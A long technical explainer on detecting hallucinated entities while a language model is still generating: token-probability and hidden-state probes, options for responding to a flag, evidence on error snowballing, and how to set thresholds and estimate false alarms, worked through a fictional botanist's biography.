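# Stopping, resampling or correcting text when a hallucination detector fires during generation

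## Streaming detectors and the possible responses to a flag

Some of what a large language model writes is false or unsupported by the document the user supplied. Such content is called hallucination, and its wording doesn't set it apart from the rest of the text. A hallucination detector scores text for how likely it is to be false or unsupported. A streaming detector does this while the model is still writing, using the prompt and the text so far. When a score passes a set threshold, the detector raises a flag, and the system around the model has to respond. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, observe that most work stops at detection, which changes nothing for the person reading the answer.

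### How a false token enters the prefix

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the prefix, meaning the prompt and everything generated so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of them, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer A to a prompt Q is therefore a product with one factor per token, as Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detectors, set it out:

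P(A | Q) = P(q₁ | Q) × P(q₂ | Q, q₁) × P(q₃ | Q, q₁, q₂) × …

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Marta Ellingsen, an invented botanist born in 1913, and the model has written "Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 19". The next token has four candidates: "31" with probability 0.4, "13" with 0.3, "12" with 0.2 and "21" with 0.1. The model samples "31". Every later token is now conditioned on "1931" as well as on the user's question, and ordinary generation never revises it. A sentence that has her at school when German troops took Bergen in 1940 would fit this text well but would be false, since a woman born in 1913 was 26 or 27 by then. When an early false claim makes later false claims more likely, researchers call it snowballing. This example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong the effect is in real text.

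### What a detector can score, and when

The signals that take the least computation are the token probabilities, because the model already calculates them to generate text. A detector can use the probability of the chosen token or the entropy of the whole distribution, H = −Σ p log p, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many candidates. For the four years above, the entropy is 1.28 (with natural logarithms). If "31" had a probability of 0.97 and the other three had 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.17. Both signals are available at every token, and the entropy is available even before the software picks the token.

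The weakness of detectors based on token probability or entropy is that they measure how predictable the wording is. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested them on long answers. Llama-3-8B answered 200 prompts from LongFact, a collection of questions that call for detailed factual answers, and the researchers split the answers into single claims and checked each one by web search. On 223 true and 223 false claims, neither probability nor entropy distinguished true from false better than chance, and counting only the tokens that belong to entities did not help. The paper's explanation is that the same fact can be phrased in many ways with different probabilities, so a low probability may only mean that the phrasing is unusual.

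A probe is a small classifier trained to turn hidden states, the vectors that the model computes for each token inside its layers, into hallucination scores. The model computes these vectors anyway, so a probe can also score every token as it appears. Most of the simpler probes are linear. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a linear probe struggles with the subtle shifts that separate a false entity from the true text around it, and uses a small neural network instead. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, train the detector and the language model together so that the hidden states become easier to classify.

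When the user or a search engine has supplied a source, a detector can compare the text with it. *LettuceDetect* (2025) describes a classifier that labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported by the documents and the question. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, compute the model's hidden states once with the retrieved documents and once without, because the documents should influence a grounded token more than an invented one. This method scores each token but requires processing the text twice. The verifier of Mulakkayala and colleagues works on whole claims. It prompts a model for a Yes or No on whether the source supports the claim, and the score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). This check has to wait until the claim is complete, usually at the end of the sentence. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language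 Models*, train separate models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score every token without a source, chiefly for errors of reasoning. Although the scores are per token, they designed the detector for finished text.

The remaining approach is to sample again and see whether the model repeats itself. To test one such method, SelfCheckGPT, Qin and colleagues drew 20 further responses and counted how many supported each claim. Semantic entropy is a related method. The system cuts the text just before an entity, draws, say, ten continuations, groups those that mean the same and computes the entropy over the groups. If four continuations gave 1931, three 1913, two 1912 and one 1921, the result would again be 1.28. Grouping by meaning keeps differences in phrasing from raising the entropy, but ten continuations make 45 pairs to compare for a single entity, and the system must first know where the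 entity begins and ends. Sampling methods therefore suit a check at the end of a sentence, or a second check on text flagged by a detector that uses less compute.

The choice is narrower still for anyone who reaches a model only through a commercial interface, because they may see its text and perhaps its token probabilities, but not its hidden states.

### The entity probe of Obeso and colleagues

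The main example from here on is the probe from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). It detects false entities (names, dates, places, quantities and citations). An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, called its entity span, whereas a claim may be spread over a sentence and only be checkable once the sentence ends. To get training data, the researchers had models write long answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet with web search mark the entities and label each as supported or not. Every token in a span gets that span's label, though some of the labels are wrong.

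The probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, w is a vector of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If w · hᵢ + b is 1.45 for the token "31", its score is 0.81. The model computes a token's hidden state only when it processes that token as input, so the score becomes available just after the token joins the prefix and before the next token does.

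An entity's score is the highest score of any token in its span. This rule is suitable because an error may affect only part of an entity. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where only the last two digits may be wrong. They build the same rule into training, which starts by scoring every token and shifts gradually towards scoring only the maximum in each span. During streaming, the system can flag an entity and act as soon as one token scores high, but it can clear an entity only after the last token.

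A second version also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model's layers. This improves detection but also changes what the model writes, whereas the linear probe alone leaves the model unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained without a penalty for changing the model's behavior cut the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalizing departures from the original model's token probabilities brought the score back to 71.2% and barely reduced detection performance.

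On LongFact answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | AUC | Recall at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy, 10 continuations | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% |

Recall is the share of hallucinated entities that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct entities that it flags by mistake. Given 100 hallucinated and 100 correct entities, the LoRA probe at this threshold flags 72 of the hallucinated ones and 10 of the correct ones. So 72 of its 82 flags are right, a flag precision of 88%. Flag precision is much lower when true claims far outnumber false ones, as they did by more than ten to one in the answers Qin and colleagues collected.

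AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 0.90 means the detector ranks nine pairs out of ten correctly. A running system uses only one threshold, so the right-hand column is more informative for that purpose. The two forms of entropy have the same AUC, but at the threshold used in that column, semantic entropy catches 39% and token entropy catches 30%.

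The token entropy result is also better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the null result of Qin and colleagues. The two studies used different models, and one evaluated entities while the other evaluated claims, but neither difference obviously explains the discrepancy. Token entropy reached 0.84 with the same 70B model on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, so long text is clearly part of the problem.

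Obeso and colleagues scored only the spans that their annotator had marked. In live use nobody marks spans, and a token between two entities can also cross the threshold. The 10% figure does not count these false alarms.

Work on newer models broadly supports this picture, with reservations. Ridder and colleagues report an AUC of 0.93 for distinguishing hallucinated tokens from others with Qwen3-4B, on their own data, where support is judged against the supplied documents. Li and colleagues score whole responses instead. For question answering with Qwen3-8B, a supervised hidden-state probe called SAPLMA reached 0.81, against 0.67 for token probability and 0.59 for semantic entropy. But all their methods that use internal states averaged 0.67, barely above the 0.66 for methods that use probabilities. Access to hidden states helps if the classifier that reads them is good. Obeso and colleagues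 found that a probe on one model can also detect hallucinations in another model's text, typically with a loss of 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC. Users of a closed model can therefore check its text by running it through an open model with a probe, though this requires running a second model.

An entity probe is worst at detecting false relations between real things. Suppose the biography goes on to say that Ellingsen studied under a certain professor at Oslo, whom she in fact never met. The professor and the university are both real, so no single token names anything fictitious. A false date of birth is easier to detect, because the annotator's instructions require an entity to be correct in its sentence and the error is confined to a few digits. For relational errors the annotator tended to mark a longer phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", so the training data includes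 some of them. They are a minority, since half of the marked spans are five tokens or shorter. The probe is also not designed to detect text that contradicts a supplied source, so a system that summarises documents needs one of the comparison methods.

### One false date and six responses

In the Ellingsen example, suppose the probe gives "Bergen" a score of 0.08, "19" a score of 0.22 and "31" a score of 0.81. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags "31". Detection delay is the number of tokens between the start of the hallucination and the flag, which is one here if the count starts at "19". *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) cites a finding that the first token of a hallucinated span is far easier to detect than those after it, with an AUC near 0.8 for the first token and 0.5 for the rest. Dates may be an exception, since their first token can be correct, as "19" is here.

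All six responses can keep the error from the reader if the system uses a buffer, a stretch of text that it holds back until it has checked it. Without a buffer, the reader may see "1931" before the system deletes it.

| Response | The text afterwards | Is "1931" in the prefix for later tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | "…botanist, born in Bergen in", and nothing more | There are no later tokens |
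| Abstain | "I don't know enough about Marta Ellingsen to answer." | No |
| Omit | "…botanist, born in Bergen." | No |
| Block the token | "…botanist, born in Bergen in 1913", or in 1912, or in 1921 | No |
| Rewind and resample | "…botanist who worked on alpine mosses." | No |
| Repair | "…botanist, born in Bergen in 1913." | Only if the correction follows the error |

Stopping means ending generation at the flag and delivering the text that passed the check. Abstaining means discarding the draft and declining to answer, which is how Obeso and colleagues tested their probe on short questions. Abstention lowers the attempt rate, the share of questions that the system answers. It is a drastic response for a biography, since one wrong year would keep the reader from getting the rest of the text.

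Omission means deleting the flagged claim and continuing to generate. Suppose a sentence says that a woman was a Norwegian botanist born in Bergen in 1931, and only the year is wrong. Three of its four claims are true, so its factual precision is 75%. Deleting the year raises the precision to 100%, but the reader learns nothing new. Deletion can also remove supported information. In an example from Mulakkayala and colleagues, the software treated "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison" as a single claim. The source supported the prison term but did not mention the date, and deleting the claim removed both.

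Blocking a token sets its probability to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. Without "31", the other three candidates add up to 0.6, and dividing by that gives "13" a probability of 0.5, "12" 0.33 and "21" 0.17. The system now writes the true year half the time and a different false year the other half. Blocking also requires the score earlier than the probe supplies it, so the system must either run each candidate through the model before choosing one or delete a token it has just written.

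Rewinding deletes text back to an earlier point, and resampling lets the same model continue from there. The result depends on how far back the system rewinds. If it rewinds to just after "19", the model has the same four candidates and picks "31" again with probability 0.4. The model may write a different sentence, one without a year, if the system rewinds to just after "botanist". *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a version for reasoning in steps. When a probe fires at one step, the system regenerates and replaces the previous step, then continues, with at most three interventions per answer. A variant in the same experiment takes less compute because it adds a fixed instruction to recheck instead of regenerating anything. *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) checks fragments during generation, and prunes and regenerates the risky ones before an error can spread.

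Repair means rewriting the flagged passage. The system may look up the year, or it may ask the model to correct itself from memory, in which case the new year comes from the same memory as the old one. Mulakkayala and colleagues had a source to work from. In one condition, they replaced the claim about the arrest with a sentence from the source, and in another, a model rewrote it as "She could face 15 years in prison". Their fullest procedure tries a rewrite first, then a quotation from the source if the rewrite fails a second check, and deletes the claim if the quotation fails too.

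*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a repair that leaves the error in the text. When a probe flags an entity, the model writes a correction or retraction, the system appends it, and generation continues. Ellingsen's biography would read "born in Bergen in 1931; correction, she was born in 1913". Both years stay in the prefix as the model writes the rest. The probes skip the inserted text, so they don't flag a wrong correction.

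## Judging how far one false claim leads to others

A system can wait until an answer is finished, then check every claim and correct the false ones. Correcting claims during generation produces a more factual text than this only if early errors cause later ones. In the Ellingsen biography, correcting the birth year early could prevent the false account of her schooldays, but not a wrong name for her teacher, which doesn't depend on the year. Readers can't tell from a finished text whether an error followed from an earlier one or arose independently. Repair loops that run during generation are built on the assumption that many errors follow from earlier ones.

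### Snowballing in yes-or-no questions

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave the effect its name. They built three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (it always was);
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had);
- whether a traveller could get from one city to another on a list of 12 one-way flights (never possible).

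A model that answers wrongly has to support its answer with something easy to check, such as a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight.

ChatGPT opened with Yes or No in 98% of its responses and GPT-4 in 96%. A model computes that opening token in a single step, which allows too little calculation to check a large number for divisors, so the answer is close to a guess. Once "No" is in the prefix, the text that follows normally gives a reason for it. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and gave the reason that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it does not.

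Across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims in a new session, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had produced these claims to agree with the opening answer, not because they lacked knowledge. However, the correct reply to every check question about primes was No, so a general tendency to answer No would also raise the percentages.

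The models made far fewer errors when they reasoned before answering. With the added instruction "Let's think step by step", their error rates were 0% on senators, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. When GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, about 95% of those responses contained a snowballed claim.

These are old models, and the researchers chose questions that would provoke the effect. The effect has since appeared in newer models on long mechanical tasks, such as keeping a running sum. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more errors when their own earlier errors were in the context. Dropping the oldest turns from Gemma3 12B's context helped, but telling it to verify its own work did not fully solve the problem. According to the summary of that work in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappeared when the models used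 their thinking mode. Thinking may not prevent it in a biography, because most facts about a person don't follow from the previous sentence the way a running total follows from the previous total.

### Runs of false claims in long answers

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked for snowballing in open-ended answers. Qwen3 models of four sizes, with thinking switched off, answered prompts from LongFact++, an extended version of LongFact with 401 topics. A Claude model with web search split the answers into claims and labelled each as supported or not. Chakrabarti then compared how often a claim was false when the claim just before it was false and when it was true. The relative risk is the ratio of these two rates, and d, in the last column below, is their difference.

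| Qwen3 model | Answers included | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | all | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.28 | 0.21 |
| 1.7B | all | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.93 | 0.40 |
| 4B | all | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.42 |
| 8B | all | 0.23 | 0.65 | 2.85 | 0.42 |
| 0.6B | mixed | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| 1.7B | mixed | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| 4B | mixed | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.21 |
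| 8B | mixed | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 0.21 |

Mixed answers contain at least one true and one false claim. The relative risk rises with model size in both samples. From 1.7B upwards, it rises mainly because larger models make fewer errors after a true claim, while the difference d hardly changes. This suggests a more modest conclusion than Chakrabarti's, which is that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models. The calculation at the end of this section shows that the number of later errors a correction can prevent depends on d.

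None of this establishes causation, because the model knows some topics less well than others. Suppose a model writes 100 claims on familiar topics, of which 20% are false, and 100 on obscure topics, of which 70% are false, and no claim influences the next. Of the 90 false claims, 20 are on familiar topics and 70 on obscure ones, so about 4 + 49 = 53 of them (59%) are followed by another false claim. Of the 110 true claims, about 16 + 21 = 37 (34%) are followed by a false one. The relative risk is 1.75 even though there is no snowballing.

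To control for this, Chakrabarti restricted the comparison to mixed answers. The restriction removes topics on which the model got everything right or everything wrong, but it keeps answers with one error in eight claims alongside answers with seven. If every answer in the invented example has eight claims, keeping only the mixed ones lowers the relative risk from 1.75 to 1.41, which is still above 1.

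Chakrabarti also checked whether random sampling produced the runs by having the models always choose the most probable token. On 32 prompts, the relative risk in mixed answers stayed above 1, at 1.43 for the 0.6B model and 1.66 for the 8B model. Sampling temperature therefore doesn't explain the runs, but the difficulty of the topic still could.

A stricter control compares each claim with the error rate of its own answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using GPT-4o's biographies of 183 people. They coded each claim as 0 if supported and 1 if not, subtracted the answer's average, and computed the correlation between neighbouring claims. It was about 0.1, and close to zero for claims further apart. If each claim depends only on the one before it, the correlation between neighbours equals d. This value is about half the one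 from Chakrabarti's mixed answers, though the models and questions also differ.

Some models also make more errors towards the end of long texts. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divided long summaries into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported each part. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised Wikipedia texts of 8,000 tokens, the scores were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Mistral-7B's scores did not decline consistently, and in human-written news summaries the score dipped in the middle and recovered. Yang and colleagues link the decline to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, because the models whose scores declined gave more weight to their own output as it grew.

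Zhao and colleagues found that factual precision fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. Snowballing would produce such a decline, but so would running out of things the model knows well, so they tested both explanations. The length of the preceding text made almost no difference to a 200-word section on someone's career, which had a precision of 92.5% after 100 words about their early life and 92.3% after 400. Precision was lower when the model wrote 400 words on either early life or career alone (86.0%) than when it divided 400 words between them (88.3%). The researchers concluded that the model states its more reliable facts first and then turns to details it is less sure of. This explanation doesn't transfer directly to summaries, where the source supplies the facts.

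A decline of this kind also inflates the relative risk, because the claims next to a late claim are also late and so more likely to be false. In Chakrabarti's data, the rate of false claims from Qwen3-8B roughly doubled between the start and the end of an answer.

### Changing an early claim and regenerating the rest

A direct way to test whether one false claim causes others is to change an early claim and let the model continue. Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. GPT-4o then wrote the rest of each biography twice, once from the original sentence and once from the altered one.

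| Part of the biography | Precision after the original opening | Precision after the falsified opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors had almost no effect on the text that followed. This is the best evidence against strong snowballing in biographies, but few later statements depend on an exact birth date, and a false profession or nationality might cause more later errors.

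Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 answers from three instruction-tuned models in which further claims followed a wrong fact. They replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and regenerated the rest. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well, so the drop evidently did not depend on the replacement being true. The result is therefore not strong support for early correction.

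One possible reason is that the original words make particular continuations more likely. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, give the example of a text about a singer, in which adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" made the name Elton John more probable. Another possible reason is that a second sample tends to look better when the first was chosen for its errors. Sadi and colleagues used two controls, the different wrong fact and a separate question about the fact, but neither regenerates the text after the original error. If either explanation is right, rewinding and resampling a sentence could improve the later text even if the new sentence is also wrong.

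The models answered the separate question correctly on only 2 of the 111 items. Zhang and colleagues found that their models had the relevant knowledge far more often when they made errors, but they asked an easier question, which was whether a stated claim was true. A model can reject a false factor of 9677 with one division, but it can't recall an obscure fact it never learned.

Errors do spread when later text has to reuse them. In another experiment by Sadi and colleagues, models read a text containing one false statement and then answered a question about it. When the text was 31 lines long, Pythia-2.8B repeated the falsehood in 95.5% of cases, though the prompts included worked examples that told the model to answer only from the text. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) altered the correctness of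 earlier output on tasks with one exact solution, such as multiplying matrices. Errors in the earlier output led to further errors, and its overall correctness mattered more than the correctness of its most recent part.

Chakrabarti tried to show that false claims cause later ones by changing the sampling instead of the text. A larger model ran alongside the smaller one. Where the smaller model gave too little probability to the larger model's top token, the procedure adjusted the next-token probabilities so that the disagreement between the models varied less across candidate tokens but kept the same average. With Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell from 35% to 13%. But the procedure acted on about 16 tokens per answer, so it could have prevented many errors directly, rather than by preventing earlier false claims that would have led to them.

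A narrower version acted only in the gap between two consecutive false claims. For Qwen3-8B, the second claim was then true in 33% or 39% of cases, depending on the strength of the adjustment. The baseline is 0% because Chakrabarti selected answers in which the second claim was false. The study's rates for mixed answers imply that a claim resampled after a false one would be true about half the time without any adjustment. This comparison is rough because the selected answers were probably harder than average, but the experiment can't show that the adjustment did more than resampling would have.

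### Corrupting and repairing a continuation

If one false claim leads a model to make others, the designer of a correction system needs to know how hard it is to return the model to correct output. Akarlar (2026) studied this inside Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*. He sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts, and 27 prompts produced at least two correct and two false completions. In 23 of the 25 prompts he analysed for timing, the correct and false completions diverged at the first generated token.

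Akarlar then copied the hidden state of one run into another run of the same prompt, at one layer and one token, and let the model continue. Copying a state from a false run into a correct one made the output false in up to 87.5% of trials. Copying a state from a correct run into a false one corrected the output in at most 33.3%, compared with 10.4% when he sampled the prompt again. He interprets this to mean that the model starts hallucinating more easily than it recovers.

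The experiment supports that reading less well than the percentages suggest. Akarlar compares the corruption rate with the same 10.4%, the share of correct answers on resampling, but the relevant comparison is the share of false answers, which could be as high as 89.6%. Any disturbance that makes the model start afresh might therefore turn a correct run false about as often. The samples are also small, at 24 trials per setting. For a repair at layer 20 and the first token after the split, the paper gives success rates of 12.5%, 29.2% and 33.3% in different places, or three, seven and eight successes. Akarlar also concludes that repair needs several consecutive steps, because success rose from 12.5% to 33.3% as he extended the copying from one token to four, but that rise is no larger than the variation among those three figures.

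He also found that the hidden state before the first generated token predicted how often each prompt would lead to a hallucination, with a correlation of 0.78. Much of the risk therefore comes from the prompt and is present before the model writes anything false.

Text systems also don't repair errors by copying hidden states. Rewinding deletes the false tokens and the states computed from them, so if the system rewinds far enough, the model has no error left to recover from. The asymmetry would matter more for a correction appended after the error, as in *Features as Rewards*.

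### How many later errors one correction prevents

The gain from an early correction follows from a simple model in which each claim is either true or false and depends only on the claim before it. Let a be the probability of a false claim after a true one, and b the probability after a false one, so that d = b − a. If Pₖ is the probability that the k-th claim after the flagged one is false, then

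Pₖ₊₁ = a(1 − Pₖ) + bPₖ = a + dPₖ

Now compare two versions of the text. In one the flagged claim stays false, so P₀ = 1, and in the other the system has corrected it, so P₀ = 0. The term a is the same in both and cancels. The gap between the versions starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of d with each claim, to d, then d², then d³. Over a long text, the extra errors after the flagged claim add up to

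d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d)

Suppose 20% of the claims that follow a true claim are false. With a relative risk of 1.71, b is 0.20 × 1.71 = 0.342 and d is 0.142, which gives 0.142 / 0.858 = 0.17 extra errors. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Rates used | a | b | d | Later errors prevented per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed 20%, relative risk 1.71 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
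| Assumed 20%, relative risk 2.85 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed answers | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B, all answers | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o biographies, neighbour correlation | – | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |

These figures assume that all of d is causal and that every repair replaces the false claim with a true one and leaves no trace of the error. If only half the repairs succeed, the gain is half as large. If half of d comes from difficult topics, the gain falls by slightly more than half. The figures for all answers are the least credible, since they don't control for topic, and the falsified biographies suggest a causal effect near zero for at least some kinds of error. If the correctness of the whole prefix matters, as it did for Amit and colleagues, errors would also have longer-lasting effects than the formula allows.

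In this model, a share of 1 − d of the benefit of a correction falls on the next claim, or 79% when d is 0.21. Once that next claim is written, correcting the flagged claim in place prevents nothing further, because the later text depends on the newly written claim. To get the benefit, the system has to correct the error before the next claim begins, or delete everything after the error and generate it again.

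Even without early correction, a check at the end would catch some of the follow-on errors. Using the value of 0.27 from the mixed answers, correcting 100 errors early prevents 27 later ones. A final check with 72% recall, the figure for the LoRA probe of Obeso and colleagues, would flag about 19 of those 27 and miss about 8. Per 100 corrections, early correction therefore leaves about 8 fewer undetected errors and about 19 fewer passages to repair or delete afterwards.

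False claims that follow from an earlier one may be harder to detect than the first. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in an answer, so a detector based on it would miss more of them. He did not run the same comparison for hidden-state probes. Early checks have done better than late ones in pipelines where several models pass text along. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), running the same checks at each handover instead of at the end cut the share of surviving hallucinations by 42.2 percentage points. However, the internal consistency score fell from 4.44 to 3.93, mostly because the system had removed claims without replacing them.

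## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

A lower threshold catches more false claims but also flags more true ones. The right threshold depends on how much harm is done by missing a false claim or flagging a true one, which varies between responses, and on how often the model writes something false.

### A threshold from the cost of errors

Suppose removing a false claim is worth b and disturbing a true one costs c. If a claim is false with probability p, acting on it gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p. On average, acting pays when p × b > (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

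p > c / (b + c)

Only the ratio of c to b matters, so the harm of one false year left in the text can serve as the unit for both. Preventing later errors adds only about 0.27 to b at the rates in Qwen3-8B's mixed answers. The values below are invented to show how much the threshold varies from one response to another.

| Response to a flagged claim | b | c | Act when the probability of error exceeds |
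|---|---|---|---|
| Send it to a slower, more accurate check | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Rewind and resample the sentence | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Omit the claim | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Decline to answer a one-fact question | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Resampling has a lower b than omission because the new sentence may also be false. Declining to write a whole biography removes a false year along with everything else in it. If removing the false year is worth 1 and the rest of the biography is worth 5, declining is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so it isn't justified even when the year is certain to be false.

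False alarms do the least harm when the system's response to them removes no content. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that reads the model's hidden states for the question and sends risky questions to a stronger model or one with a search engine. A false alarm there only adds time and computation, so a low threshold is reasonable.

The rule requires a probability, but a detector's score may not be one. Scores are calibrated if they match how often entities are false, so that, for example, 30% of the entities that score 0.3 are false. AUC doesn't measure this because it depends only on how the scores rank the entities. Squaring every score would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC. The usual way to calibrate scores is to label a sample of the system's own output, group the entities by score, and replace each score with the share of false entities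 in its group.

A change in the base rate, the share of entities that are false, also breaks calibration. Suppose the probe's 0.81 for "31" in the Ellingsen biography was calibrated on data in which half the entities were false, but only a tenth are false in live use. The original odds of error were 0.81 / 0.19 = 4.26. Because the base-rate odds have dropped from 1:1 to 1:9, the new odds of error are 4.26 / 9 = 0.47, a probability of 32%. This is just below the table's 33% threshold for omission. The correction assumes that the distribution of scores within each group, false entities and true ones, hasn't changed.

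Errors by an automatic annotator can bias the estimated base rate. Obeso and colleagues tested theirs on rewritten Wikipedia passages with planted errors. It caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly rejected 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If 4 of 40 entities were false, an annotator with these rates would reject on average 3.2 false entities and 5.7 true ones, giving an apparent error rate of 22% instead of 10%. The true rate is (observed rate − F) / (R − F), where R is the annotator's recall and F is its false positive rate. In this example, that is (0.223 − 0.158) / (0.806 − 0.158) = 0.10.

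### Forty entities, four of them false

On long text, the LoRA probe of Obeso and colleagues has about 70% recall and a false positive rate of about 10%. If we assume for now that its errors are independent of one another, then in an answer with 40 entities, 4 of them false, it would flag on average 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 false entities and 36 × 0.1 = 3.6 true ones. Flag precision would be 2.8 / 6.4 = 44%, so more than half of the system's interventions would disturb something correct.

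With base rate π, recall R and false positive rate F, the general formula is

flag precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Only 27% of the same detector's flags are correct when one entity in 20 is false, and 12.5% when one in 50 is. If the operator switches to a more accurate language model and keeps the detector and threshold, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms.

At a 10% false positive rate per entity, an answer with 40 correct entities has only a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) of passing without a flag. For 90% of such answers to pass, the rate per entity would have to be about 0.26% (1 − 0.9^(1/40)).

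Obeso and colleagues don't report recall at a rate this low. We can estimate it roughly by assuming that the scores of true and false entities follow two normal curves of equal width. For the LoRA probe's AUC of 0.905, this assumption predicts 72% recall at a 10% false positive rate, which matches the measured figure, though it may fit less well at the extremes. The table applies this method to the 40-entity example, starting from 70% recall. The last column is the average gain per answer from omitting flagged claims, with b = 1 and c = 0.5.

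| False positive rate | Recall | True flags | False flags | Flag precision | All-correct answers that pass | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 44% | 1.5% | 1.0 |
| 3% | 47% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 64% | 30% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 30% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 77% | 67% | 1.0 |
| 0.26% | 16% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 87% | 90% | 0.6 |

A threshold that lets 90% of correct answers through catches about one false entity in six. The best of these settings is 3% for omission and 10% for a second check with the costs given earlier.

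Flag precision is an average over all flags, so comparing it directly with c / (b + c) can mislead an operator. That ratio applies to the probability that an entity right at the threshold is false. At the 10% setting, flag precision is 44%, above the 33% that omission requires, but an entity that only just crosses the threshold has about an 18% chance of being false, so omitting it loses more than it gains.

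### When errors cluster

Detector errors are unlikely to be independent. If an answer is about an obscure topic or has an unusual style, the detector may score all of it too high. This clustering doesn't change the average counts of 2.8 and 3.6, but it changes how the flags are spread across answers. Suppose the false positive rate is 2.5% in four answers out of five and 40% in the fifth, which still averages 10%. Most answers then get about one false flag, and the rest get about 16. The share of all-correct answers that pass without a flag is 0.8 × 0.975⁴⁰, or 29%, instead of 1.5%.

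Clustering also makes the detector more likely to miss every false entity in an answer. If its errors are independent, it misses all four false entities in 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8% of answers. If its recall is 95% in half of the answers and 45% in the other half, its average recall is still 70%, but it misses all four in 4.6% of answers.

The language model's errors also cluster by topic. Suppose a quarter of the answers contain 16 false entities each and the rest contain none, which keeps the average at four. If the false positive rate is again constant at 10%, an answer with false entities gets an average of 11.2 true flags and 2.4 false ones, a precision of 82%. The other answers get an average of four flags, all false. A flag is therefore stronger evidence of an error in an answer with many flags than when it is the only one, and a system that delays its output by a few sentences can use the number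 of flags so far to adjust the probability of error.

### A second check on flagged spans

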